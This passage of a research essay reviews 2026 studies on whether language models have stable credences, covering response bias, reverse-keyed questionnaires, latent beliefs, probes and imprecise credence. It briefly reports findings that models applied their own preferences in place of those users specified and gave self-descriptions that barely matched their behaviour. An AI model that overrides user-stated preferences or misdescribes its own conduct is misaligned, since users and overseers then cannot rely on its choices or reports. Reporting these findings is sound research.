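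Pal and colleagues disagree with Smolin and Wilder partly because the two studies apply different standards. Pal and colleagues count a bet as inconsistent whenever it is on the wrong side of the market price. Smolin and Wilder's main test allows each prompt its own threshold. If a model accepts a bet only when its belief is above one half, but should accept it above one third, every belief in between produces a mistake by Pal and colleagues' standard, while Smolin and Wilder's concordance may not fall at all.

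Pal and colleagues still found only moderate consistency in two further tests that did not depend on a threshold. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a search tool if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them that their answer was wrong. Models should search more and back down more when they are less confident. Most did so to some extent, but for some combinations of model and method, confidence was essentially unrelated to use of the search tool. The two studies do conflict here, at least over whether the pattern extends to actions of this kind. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about a case fully described in the prompt, and leave other tasks to future work.

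The studies also differ over capability. In Pal and colleagues' tests, consistency had an average rank correlation of .51 with task performance and only .17 with calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the two studies have no model in common. The newer and stronger models in the later study may simply act more consistently, but these results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Terra would use a search tool when it should.

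A model may sometimes fail to act on a credence because of its preferences. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was informative, but they mostly kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and declining would have been better. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work by Yamin and colleagues in which models tended to use their own preferences instead of those a user had specified. A model that gives more weight to answering than to the stated penalty will answer even at low confidence, however stable its credence is.

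## When averaging a model's answers recovers response bias

Smolin and Wilder could check the latent beliefs they estimated against bets and decisions. Most studies of a model's attitudes or personality have no such check and rely on how consistently the model answers a questionnaire. By that standard, averaging works well for language models. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires, one item per request. Three items appeared twice in the same questionnaire, and the models' answers to the two copies correlated at .55. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires. Each model's average answer across the 35 items' first appearances correlated at .915 with its average across their second appearances.

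This resembles the result from the election panels of the 1990s, where scales were much more stable than single questions. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the figures of .55 and .915 come from different items, but a second round clearly reproduces the average of many answers.

The high correlation also shows that a model's answers to different items have something in common, since averaging unrelated answers would have left the correlation at about .55. Raising it to .915 with 35 items requires an average correlation of only about .13 between answers to different items. Averaging preserves what the answers share, which could be a trait that the items measure or could be response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, regardless of what the item says.

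### Reverse-keyed items

To separate a trait from a bias, researchers need items on which the two affect the answer in opposite directions. In a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a high level of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything agrees with both. Achen's check for a habit of agreeing relied on the same idea.

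Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as an equation:

answer = m + k(θ – m) + b + e.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the respondent's bias and e is random noise. The key k is +1 for a forward item and –1 for a reverse item. If every item is forward-keyed, the equation reduces to θ + b + e, which is the measurement-error model with a bias added to the true score. No amount of forward-keyed data can separate the bias from the true score.

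With enough items of each kind, the noise averages out and leaves

forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m – θ + b.

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (forward average – reverse average)/2

b = (forward average + reverse average)/2 – m.

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 4.0 on the forward items and 3.6 on the reverse items. Its trait score is 3 + (4.0 – 3.6)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6)/2 – 3 = 0.8. The trait score is barely above the midpoint, but a questionnaire with only forward items would give 4.0. One with only reverse items would give 2.4, after the usual step of subtracting each answer from 6. Using a hundred forward items instead of ten would make the 4.0 more precise but would not remove the bias.

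If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is θ + (1 – 2p)b. The bias therefore cancels completely only when half the items are reverse-keyed.

### Reliability with and without reverse items

Cronbach's alpha rises when answers to different items move together, so it does not distinguish a common trait from a common bias. For example, suppose two populations answer ten items with a noise variance of 1. If one has a trait variance of .9 and a bias variance of .1, and the other has a trait variance of .1 and a bias variance of .9, alpha is the same for both.

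| Ten-item questionnaire | Alpha if respondents differ mainly in trait | Alpha if they differ mainly in bias |
|---|---|---|
| All forward | .91 | .91 |
| Seven forward, three reverse | .89 | .47 |
| Five forward, five reverse | .89 | .00 |

With only forward items, the populations look identical because alpha depends on the sum of the two variances. Adding reverse items distinguishes them because, after reverse-scoring, a respondent who leans towards agreement scores too high on the forward items and too low on the reverse items.

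Alpha can even be negative. If traits had a variance of .05 and biases a variance of .95, the balanced questionnaire would have an alpha of –.37. Items meant to measure the same trait would then tend to move in opposite directions.

### Fifty-six models compared with people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary, a 300-item personality inventory and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking. The inventory measures five traits with roughly balanced sets of items. The researchers presented each item to the models in a fresh conversation at temperature zero, and compared the models with 20,993 people who had completed the inventory and 1,507 who had completed the risk battery.

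The first test correlated respondents' forward averages with their reverse averages. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Across the five personality traits, it ranged from –.69 to –.82 for people and from +.61 to +.81 for models. If traits and biases are unrelated and noise is negligible, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. That is 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. The models' correlations still ranged from +.55 to +.74 after excluding five models that had given every item in the inventory the same number.

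Reliability followed the pattern in the table. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at –.95 with the models' average inter-item correlation, compared with –.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas reached .85 to .96, and their answers were more consistent than people's. On balanced instruments, consistency fell to about zero and alpha turned negative, reaching –.52 on one behavioural task. The pattern appeared under ten prompting conditions and in both the smaller and the larger open models. Leaving out reverse items that contained a negation hardly changed the personality results, even though models often mishandle the word "not".

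More capable models showed somewhat less response bias. Among the open models, bias declined only slightly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models had smaller biases. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues also found that even the proprietary models were consistently more biased than the average person. But this comparison understates how biased individual people are, because averaging over thousands of respondents cancels biases in opposite directions. Comparing models with individuals overstates people's bias, because random error inflates the estimate for each person. The real gap between proprietary models and people probably lies between the estimates from these two comparisons.

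The bias share of 81 to 90 percent describes differences between models, so it does not mean that bias determines most of any one model's answer. Like reliability, it depends on how widely the traits are spread, and the models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint. If a group of models had identical traits and tiny biases, the bias share would be 100 percent.

### What the bias could consist of

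The equation counts anything that shifts answers to forward and reverse items in the same direction as bias. For example, a model asked whether it likes going to parties and whether it prefers quiet evenings at home might reasonably disagree strongly with both, because it does neither. The formulas would give it a trait of 3 and a bias of –2, even though it had understood both items. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many of their items assume a body or a will, and that stable traits might emerge with items better suited to language models.

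Plisiecki and colleagues' results suggest that such answers explain part of the pattern. They found that a single component, a weighted sum of questionnaire scores, accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in the models' scores on all 45 questionnaires. Models with high scores on this component were more likely to say, for example, that their emotions felt overwhelming or that they were confused about how they felt. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human would, the variance between models fell by about 61 percent. A fixed habit of choosing one end of the scale should have persisted in this role, though a clear idea of how people usually answer may have outweighed it.

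Three psychology students also rated 300 of the statements on six properties, without seeing the models' answers. Statements about inner experience tended to correlate more positively with the component, and statements that put the respondent in a good light tended to correlate more negatively. The six properties explained 22.1 percent of the variation in these correlations. Content therefore matters, but response bias could also explain much of the variation.

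Agreeing with statements is also different from choosing high numbers. Seven of the ten statements with the most negative correlations came from one questionnaire, the Behavioral Inhibition/Activation Scale, whose standard version puts agreement at the low end of the scale. This suggests that the component reflects a readiness to agree more than a preference for high numbers. Meyer and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which they have not tested, of reversing the response scale on half the items. That would cancel a preference for high numbers but not a tendency to agree, because a model with that tendency would still choose "agree" when it was at the other end of the scale.

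Items about parties cannot explain the results on choices between gambles, where consistency also collapsed. In those tasks, the riskier gamble is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so a model that always picks B looks biased. In one task, however, the order of the options coincided with whether the gambles involved gains or losses. A model that takes more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, as people often do, would then look as if it favoured one label.

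Some models leaned towards disagreement, so the bias does not look like a simple product of training models to please users, which should make them all lean towards agreement. Each model's bias was fairly stable, especially within one type of questionnaire. Averaging therefore recovers a real tendency in how the model responds, but that tendency may have nothing to do with the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure.

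Balanced items do not remove every distortion either. A model trained to appear kind will agree that it is considerate and disagree that it is cruel, and the equation will count this as a trait. Meyer and colleagues tested models only after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and only in their default role. They included ten proprietary models, which is too few for firm conclusions about proprietary models as a group.

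### Paraphrases that keep the same direction

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) report the most impressive evidence for stable answers. They gave eight models an 18-item inventory on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and then a paraphrased version. Each version produced 32 average scores, one for each model on each of four scales. The two sets of scores correlated at .99 and differed by an average of only .15 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

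This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on the exact wording, which the models may have seen in training. But it does not test for response bias, because the paraphrases kept each item's meaning and scoring direction. The expected score is θ + (1 – 2p)b in both versions, with the same p, so any bias left in the first version's score will also be in the second's. The inventory contains some reverse-worded items, which would cancel part of any bias. Comparing them with the forward-worded items would show how much remained.

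Part of the .99 correlation also comes from differences between scales rather than between models, because every model scored highest on "enticing". The "good" scale reuses items from the other three, so the 32 scores are not independent. The average difference of .15 points is therefore more informative than the correlation.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues' other survey provides better evidence that models respond to content. It asked 42 questions about subjects such as human nature and free will, and listed the possible positions in a new random order each time, so a model that favoured the first option would have chosen different positions between runs. Two runs of the same model selected different positions only 13 percent of the time on average, compared with 22 percent for runs of two different models. On 53 of the 119 positions, all eight models either endorsed the position in every run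 or rejected it in every run. A preference for a place in the list could not produce this agreement, but a shared sense of which answers sound reasonable could.

### An instrument written for language models

The objection about parties and feelings does not apply to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), because its 300 items are about things that language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing requests. Contreras had 25 models answer each item 30 times. Factor analysis of the 240 agree-disagree items produced five scales (responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity), with alphas from .93 to .97.

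The scales hardly predicted behaviour. Contreras collected the models' replies to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The models' self-reports correlated with these ratings at .09 on average, and the highest correlation was .40, for verbosity. People's ratings correlated at .51 with those of a panel of three language models, so noise in the ratings does not explain their weak correlation with the self-reports. Contreras concludes that the models' descriptions of themselves are largely disconnected from what they do.

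The instrument's scoring suggests an additional explanation, that a readiness to agree may have strongly influenced the answers. Contreras reverse-keyed about half the original items, but factor analysis regrouped them, and in at least four of the five final scales all the items now count in the same direction. A model gets a high score for responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29 statements, including one about following instructions exactly as stated and one about using its own judgement of what the user needs. It gets a high score for boldness by agreeing with all ten statements, including one about adding reminders that situations differ and one about stating things plainly without qualification. If the readiness to agree was strong, factor analysis would tend to group items in this way even when their meanings were nearly opposite.

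The correlations between the scales also suggest a general tendency to agree. High scores for boldness and guardedness come from agreeing, while high scores for responsiveness and deference come from disagreeing. Responsiveness correlated at –.63 with boldness and +.43 with deference, and deference correlated at –.64 with guardedness. A tendency to agree would produce all three signs. But the other correlations were weak, and a single tendency should have produced one scale instead of five, so content must have influenced the answers too.

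Contreras recognises that a habit of agreeing may have inflated the alphas. That habit may also help explain the gap between self-report and behaviour, since a score that is mostly response bias would hardly predict how cautious or original a model is. The study is therefore strong evidence that a reliable score can be nearly useless, but weaker evidence that models cannot describe themselves, because scales with balanced items might predict behaviour better.

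The same 25 models also took a standard 44-item personality inventory. Extraversion had an alpha of .93 on its forward items but only .17 when the reverse items were included. Contreras then used only the forward items, which restores the high alpha by discarding the items that revealed the problem. The other traits are harder to reconcile with the findings of Meyer and colleagues. Conscientiousness and agreeableness each have four reverse-keyed items out of nine, so the earlier pattern implies alphas near zero, but they were .72 and .63. Contreras's models were generally larger, so bias may matter less in more capable models.

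### Political stances in different formats

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, varied the answer format as well as the wording. They showed models social media posts by politicians from ruling and opposition parties, and measured each model's stance in three ways. They used five multiple-choice prompts about whether the model supported the post, agreed with it and so on. They used one prompt to get a reply to the politician, and another to get a comment the model would add when sharing the post. A separate model classified the replies and comments as supporting, opposing, neutral or uncertain.

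In 73 percent of 2,000 cases with the model Gemma 3 12B, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers matched. All three methods produced the same stance in only 48.9 percent of those consistent cases, or about 36 percent of all 2,000. An average of the five multiple-choice answers would therefore have looked reliable but been a poor guide to what the model wrote in its own words. Some of the mismatches were mild. Two annotators who examined 30 inconsistent cases found many hedged or indirect stances, as well as answers that missed the main point of the post.

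Osman and colleagues excluded cases in which the methods conflicted before comparing the models' politics. This removes much of the noise but not response bias, because a model that supported every post would pass the filter every time. In the results, DictaLM never opposed any political group, and EuroLLM supported every group more often than it opposed that group. Osman and colleagues attribute both patterns to a general tendency to agree.

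Comparing rival parties works a little like reverse keying, since a model with a political position should often support one side and oppose the other. GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 4 percent of posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17 percent. It supported 42 percent of the Russian opposition's posts and opposed 2 percent. A habit of agreeing cannot explain this reversal. Comparing parties is less exact than comparing opposite items, however, because political rivals sometimes want the same thing. All the models supported posts from both sides of Ukrainian politics, and the two sides may well agree about the war with Russia.

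### Reverse keying for probabilities

Researchers can apply the same test to a model's credences by asking about a proposition and its negation. Suppose a model's stated probabilities average .80 for rain tomorrow and .40 for no rain. With a midpoint of .5, the formulas give a credence of .5 + (.80 – .40)/2, or .70, and a bias of (.80 + .40)/2 – .5, or .10. Averaging the answers to a hundred paraphrases of the rain question alone would still have given .80, which includes the bias.

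A bias that is the same for every proposition shifts all the estimated credences without changing their order, as the general effect of a wording does. Smolin and Wilder inferred latent beliefs whose scale comes from the model's stated probabilities, so these beliefs could all be too high by the same amount and still predict the model's decisions well.

Asking about the negation does not catch every distortion. In the account Zhu and Griffiths favour, all of a model's reports are pulled towards one half. A model with an underlying probability of .70 for rain might then report .66 for rain and .34 for no rain. Those answers add up to 1, so the estimated bias is zero, but the estimated credence is .66 instead of .70.

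## Whether a recovered score justifies attributing a stable credence

Smolin and Wilder's latent beliefs are strong candidates for credences, because they predict what a model will decide as well as what number it will state. Getting from such a score to the conclusion that the model has a stable credence takes five premises:

1. The model's answers to equivalent prompts about a proposition share a component.
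2. That component is not response bias.
3. It belongs to the model, and does not merely reflect the case described in the prompt.
4. It predicts choices that researchers did not use to estimate it.
5. It persists across the contexts for which someone claims the credence.

The conclusion can also be weaker or stronger. A credence of .7 may be only a useful summary of the model's answers. It may be a disposition to answer, advise and bet like someone who thinks the proposition 70 percent likely. Or it may be an internal state that causes the model to do so.

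### Agreement between wordings

Researchers can test for a shared component by comparing a model's answers to differently worded requests, and some recent models pass easily. Passing alone supports only the claim that the average answer is a useful summary, since even someone who answers by tossing coins has a stable average.

Asking about the negation of each proposition tests whether the shared component is response bias. A score could well fail this test, since bias explained most of the differences between models in the personality data of Meyer and colleagues. A score that passes summarises what the model answers about the proposition, not just how it uses the scale, though it could still be unrelated to anything else the model does.

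### The case or the model

One of Smolin and Wilder's medical prompts lists twelve facts about a 70-year-old man, including that he has neither diabetes nor high blood pressure. Any competent reader would think kidney disease more likely in a 70-year-old with both conditions than in a healthy 25-year-old. A model's 16 answers will therefore rise and fall together from patient to patient, and one latent variable will predict them well, even if it only summarises the patient's profile. Surveys largely avoid this problem because everyone answers the same question, so differences between answers must come from the respondents or from error.

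A better test is whether a model's own inferred belief predicts its answers better than another model's inferred belief does. Suppose each model's belief about a case is the sum of what any competent reader would conclude and a departure peculiar to that model. Across cases, beliefs have a variance of 1, and a share s of it comes from the departures. Two models' beliefs then correlate at 1 – s. Suppose also that each answer adds noise with a variance of .1, and that researchers know both models' beliefs exactly. If everything is normally distributed, a predictor that correlates with the answers at r puts a share 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of pairs of cases in the right order. This gives the following concordances:

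| Share of the variance peculiar to each model | Predicting from the model's own belief | Predicting from another model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .90 | .90 |
| 10 percent | .90 | .83 |
| 50 percent | .90 | .66 |

A model's own belief predicts its answers equally well in every row, so the concordances of about .8 to .95 that Smolin and Wilder found for highly capable models do not show how much of a model's latent belief is specific to that model.

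In practice, researchers would have to estimate the beliefs, and errors in the estimates could mislead them. In the row with 10 percent, another model's belief becomes the better predictor once the error in the model's own inferred belief has a variance above .23, even though the model does have views of its own. The attenuation formula can correct for this. Researchers would infer two scores for each model, one from its probability judgements and one from its decisions, and calculate

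correlation between the two models' beliefs = √(across₁ × across₂) / √(within₁ × within₂).

If each model's judgements correlate at .80 with its own decisions and at .72 with the other model's decisions, the two models' beliefs correlate at .72/.80, or .90. About a tenth of the variance in each model's beliefs is then peculiar to that model. A correlation near 1 would mean that the latent variable mostly describes the case.

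Smolin and Wilder fitted each model separately, so they did not make this comparison. Their data should allow it, because the nine models answered the same prompts about the same cases. Two studies described earlier made similar comparisons. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that runs of the same model agreed on philosophical positions more often than runs of different models did, and Hung found that a small part of the differences between models' rankings was consistent across instruments. Models therefore seem to have some lasting traits of their own, but neither study measured probabilities.

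A correlation of 1 between models would undermine the inference from a successful latent variable to a fact about one particular model, because researchers could have predicted that model's answers just as well by asking a different one. It would not prove that the models lack credences. Two doctors who read the same chart may both conclude that a patient has an 80 percent chance of being ill, and each then has that credence.

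Cases in which the prompt contains no evidence are more informative, because the model has to rely on what it learned in training. The most informative cases are mistakes that other models don't make, because nobody could predict them from the facts or from the other models' answers. The DeepSeek model that kept giving the same wrong answer about a boxer may be an example, but researchers would have to check whether other models give that answer too, since models that learned from the same text may share many mistakes.

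Smolin and Wilder's experiments with separate pieces of reasoning avoid part of the problem. All the reasoning about a case started from the same prompt, so the evidence in the prompt cannot explain why the conclusions differ. But the reasoning then becomes part of the text the model reads before it answers. A different model might reach the same conclusion after reading the same reasoning, and researchers could test this.

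### Choices the researcher has not seen

If a recovered score predicts a model's new choices, that supports the claim that the model has a disposition. Interpretationists need nothing more to attribute a belief. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from a 2025 paper by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". Dispositionalism, a related view, identifies beliefs with patterns of behaviour, without the emphasis on interpretation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that on both views, what matters is how the system is disposed to act.

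Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that if interpretationism is true, producing new names for new things is evidence that a language model has beliefs, desires and intentions. They add that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should therefore become more confident that models have these attitudes.

Interpretationists also have a good answer to the worry about the evidence in the prompt. A statistical formula based on the twelve facts might predict a model's screening decisions as well as a latent belief does, but it would be useless for predicting the model's decisions in a game of Werewolf. An equation relating beliefs to bets and thresholds, however, predicted the strongest models' decisions in domains Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. That gives researchers a reason to attribute beliefs to these models,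 in addition to listing the facts they responded to.

The definition is weak because it sets no minimum for "sufficiently well". The answer also seems to depend on the task, since Pal and colleagues found models whose stated confidence was essentially unrelated to when they used a search tool. An interpretationist can reply that believing comes in degrees, and that a model may have a credence for the purposes of betting but not for using tools. This is reasonable, but it makes the attribution much narrower than it sounds, because "the model's credence is .7" would then mean only that .7 predicts a certain range of its choices.

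### Rewording and new information

Survey researchers can test whether people's attitudes are stable by interviewing them again after some years. Repeating a prompt next year is a much weaker test of a language model, because if nobody changes the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), its answers in a new conversation will have the same distribution, whether or not it has credences. To test a model's stability, researchers have to vary the context instead.

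The contexts in which a credence must be stable depend on what is supposed to hold it. Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers three main candidates: a single running instance of a model, a persona (a character the model adopts) within one instance, and a persona of the model as a whole. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* favours virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and attributes "quasi-beliefs" to them. A credence that belongs to one conversation needs to survive rewording only within that conversation, while one that belongs to the model itself should recur across conversations.

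A credence should also stay the same when the prompt is reworded, since rewording adds no information, but change in response to new evidence. A model that answered .7 regardless of the evidence would give stable answers but forecast poorly.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured something closer to stability under new information. They asked how often a belief survives when the model considers it alongside other statements that it does not reject. For instance, a model might find both "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" very probable, but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris. In symbols, the graded stability of a belief P is

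γ(P) = number of statements x for which Pr(P given x) > t / number of statements x,

where x ranges over the other statements that the model does not disbelieve and t is the minimum probability for a belief. If there are 100 such statements and the probability of P stays above t alongside 80 of them, the graded stability of P is .80.

Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities from inside the models, using probes trained to classify a statement as true, false or neither. The "neither" statements were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. Statements that the probe classified as true counted as beliefs, and the threshold t was the lowest probability of "true" among them. To estimate the probability of P given x, they applied a similar probe to the sentence "Given x, P."

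They tested 12 open models, released in 2024 and early 2025, on three subjects. The typical model's average stability was .88 for the locations of cities, .74 for definitions of words and .71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability on its own typically explained only 39 to 47 percent of the variance in its stability, so two equally probable beliefs could differ considerably in stability.

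Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicted behaviour. They paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. This is only weak evidence, because the confidence interval included zero in 24 of the 36 combinations and was entirely negative in one. The effects were also small, with a median of .011 to .026 on a probability scale. The test counted movement in either direction, so a model that became more confident under challenge was counted as less steady.

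The measure does not cleanly separate rewording from new information either. Most statements about one city's location provide no evidence about another's, so adding them should barely change a belief's probability. If the probability still falls below the threshold, the likely cause is the extra text itself, so the fall is more like an effect of wording than a response to evidence. A disagreeing user also provides little evidence. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to vary how relevant and reliable the new information is to separate fragility from proper responsiveness.

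Dies and colleagues' comparison between models raises the same problem as the kidney patients did. After removing the part of stability that a belief's probability explained, they found that the same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile across models. The correlation was positive for 99.0 percent of pairs of models, with medians of .23 to .31, so the leftover differences are not pure noise. But all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe. Dies and colleagues caution that the correlation could come from the statements or the measurement method rather than from how beliefs are related inside each model.

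### Evidence from inside the model

All five premises could be true of a system's behaviour without anyone knowing what produces it. To support the claim that a credence is an internal state, researchers have to look for one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a representation inside a model is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

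- Accuracy: it is mostly right about subjects on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys the rules of logic and probability, and stays the same when a sentence changes but its meaning does not.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its answers.

Stability under rewording is thus part of one of the four standards. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is too weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent. Accuracy alone is also too weak. In their earlier work, the accuracy of probes that had identified true statements more than 80 percent of the time fell to between 40 and 60 percent when the data included negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the internal activity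 that seems to represent "true" so that it represents "false", then see whether the model's answers change accordingly.

The probabilities that Dies and colleagues estimated with probes are fairly close to coherent. At most 0.21 percent of pairs of statements had exactly coherent probabilities, but the typical adjustment needed to make them coherent was only 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the subject. The estimates for two statements joined by "and" changed with the order of the statements, which does not affect the meaning, so looking inside a model does not eliminate wording effects. Dies and colleagues describe their probabilities as estimates of how strongly a model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of a unique credence.

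Herrmann and Levinstein turned to internal evidence because they doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. They wrote that language models do not plan far ahead and cannot collect the winnings from a bet. The objection about planning is weaker for models that work as agents. *AI Wellbeing* discusses an agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and argues that its many conversations that day make little sense without that goal. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) goes further and argues that methods based on internal representations are too fragile, so research should start from behaviour.

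Both probing and behavioural evidence are needed here. A probe can find a representation that the model never uses, and only a change in behaviour can show that the model uses it. But behaviour cannot distinguish a stored credence from one that the model works out afresh for each prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) examined both kinds of evidence in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They argue that language models meet the main philosophical conditions for having internal representations, but find the evidence on whether the models have beliefs and desires inconclusive.

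### Doubts about the measurements

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have credences but doubt that the usual methods measure them. They use "credence" to mean a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, and argue that most researchers do too. For example, researchers who want honest models distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person, even though both could state the same probabilities.

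One of their objections is that a user can change how often a model answers "Yes" by adjusting a setting such as temperature, without changing anything the model learned. If a model chooses between "Yes" and "No" in proportion to their probabilities, its log-odds of answering "Yes" are inversely proportional to the temperature. A model that answers "Yes" 80 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 will do so 94 percent of the time at 0.5 and 67 percent of the time at 2. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, is the least arbitrary choice. Smolin and Wilder used that value throughout.

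Another objection is that a model assigns probabilities to words, whereas credences are about propositions. Asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model could answer "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low to represent its credence. Adding up the probabilities of all the affirmative words still leaves it unclear how to count "probably". The probabilities also change between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and choosing either wording as the correct one would be arbitrary.

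Averaging over equivalent questions avoids that arbitrary choice. Keeling and Street consider a version of this solution but reply that it needs its own justification, since nobody has explained why the average should reveal a credence. Measurement-error models do not provide that justification, because they would produce a true score whether or not a credence existed.

Successful prediction can justify a measurement before anyone understands the mechanism, which is the best answer to the complaint that averaging has no justification at all. If a score inferred from a model's stated probabilities predicts which bets the model will accept, the score must be tracking something that influences both the model's answers and its bets. But this is stronger evidence for a disposition than for a mental state. Keeling and Street would still ask whether a credence explains the model's behaviour better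 than learned patterns of language do.

### Spread as an imprecise credence

On another view, variation between wordings is part of the attitude, not an error in measuring it. An imprecise credence is a range of probabilities, such as .5 to .8, instead of a single number. People might have one when their evidence is thin. If a model answers anywhere from .5 to .8 depending on the wording, perhaps that range is its credence, and averaging the answers to .65 makes the credence look more precise than it is. If the answers run from .1 to .9, perhaps the model has no credence at all. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly worry that if a model's belief depended on how someone phrased a comparison between two numbers, it would be unclear what the model really believed.

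Averaging can hide how much a model's answers vary. If answers to different wordings have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average over 400 wordings has a standard error of 25/√400, or about one point, but a typical single answer is still about 25 points from the average. People consult the model with one wording at a time, so even a very precise average may be a poor guide to how the model will act in any given conversation.

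Defenders of precise credences can reply that noisy thermometer readings don't mean that the temperature is a range. Distinguishing a precise credence measured with noise from a credence that is itself a range requires a test within a single context. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. A model with a credence of about .65 should usually be willing to either buy or sell the ticket for 65 cents, and random error would only affect which it chose. A cautious model with a credence of .5 to .8 would refuse both, because it would pay no more than 50 cents and accept no less than 80.

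A dislike of risk could also make a model refuse both. Researchers could check by telling the model that a box holds 100 balls, 65 of them red, and offering a ticket that pays if a ball drawn from the box is red. A model that dislikes risk should refuse to trade that ticket too. If the model refuses only the ticket about rain, it probably has an imprecise credence.

Either a dislike of risk or caution about an imprecise credence could explain why many of Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were especially reluctant to bet. The strongest models showed little sign of this reluctance, so a single number seems a fair description of their credences on those tasks. But some theories of imprecise credence permit either accepting or declining a bet whose price falls within the credence's range. A model that followed such a theory could accept the same bets as one with a precise credence and random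 error, so we could not tell the two apart from their bets alone.
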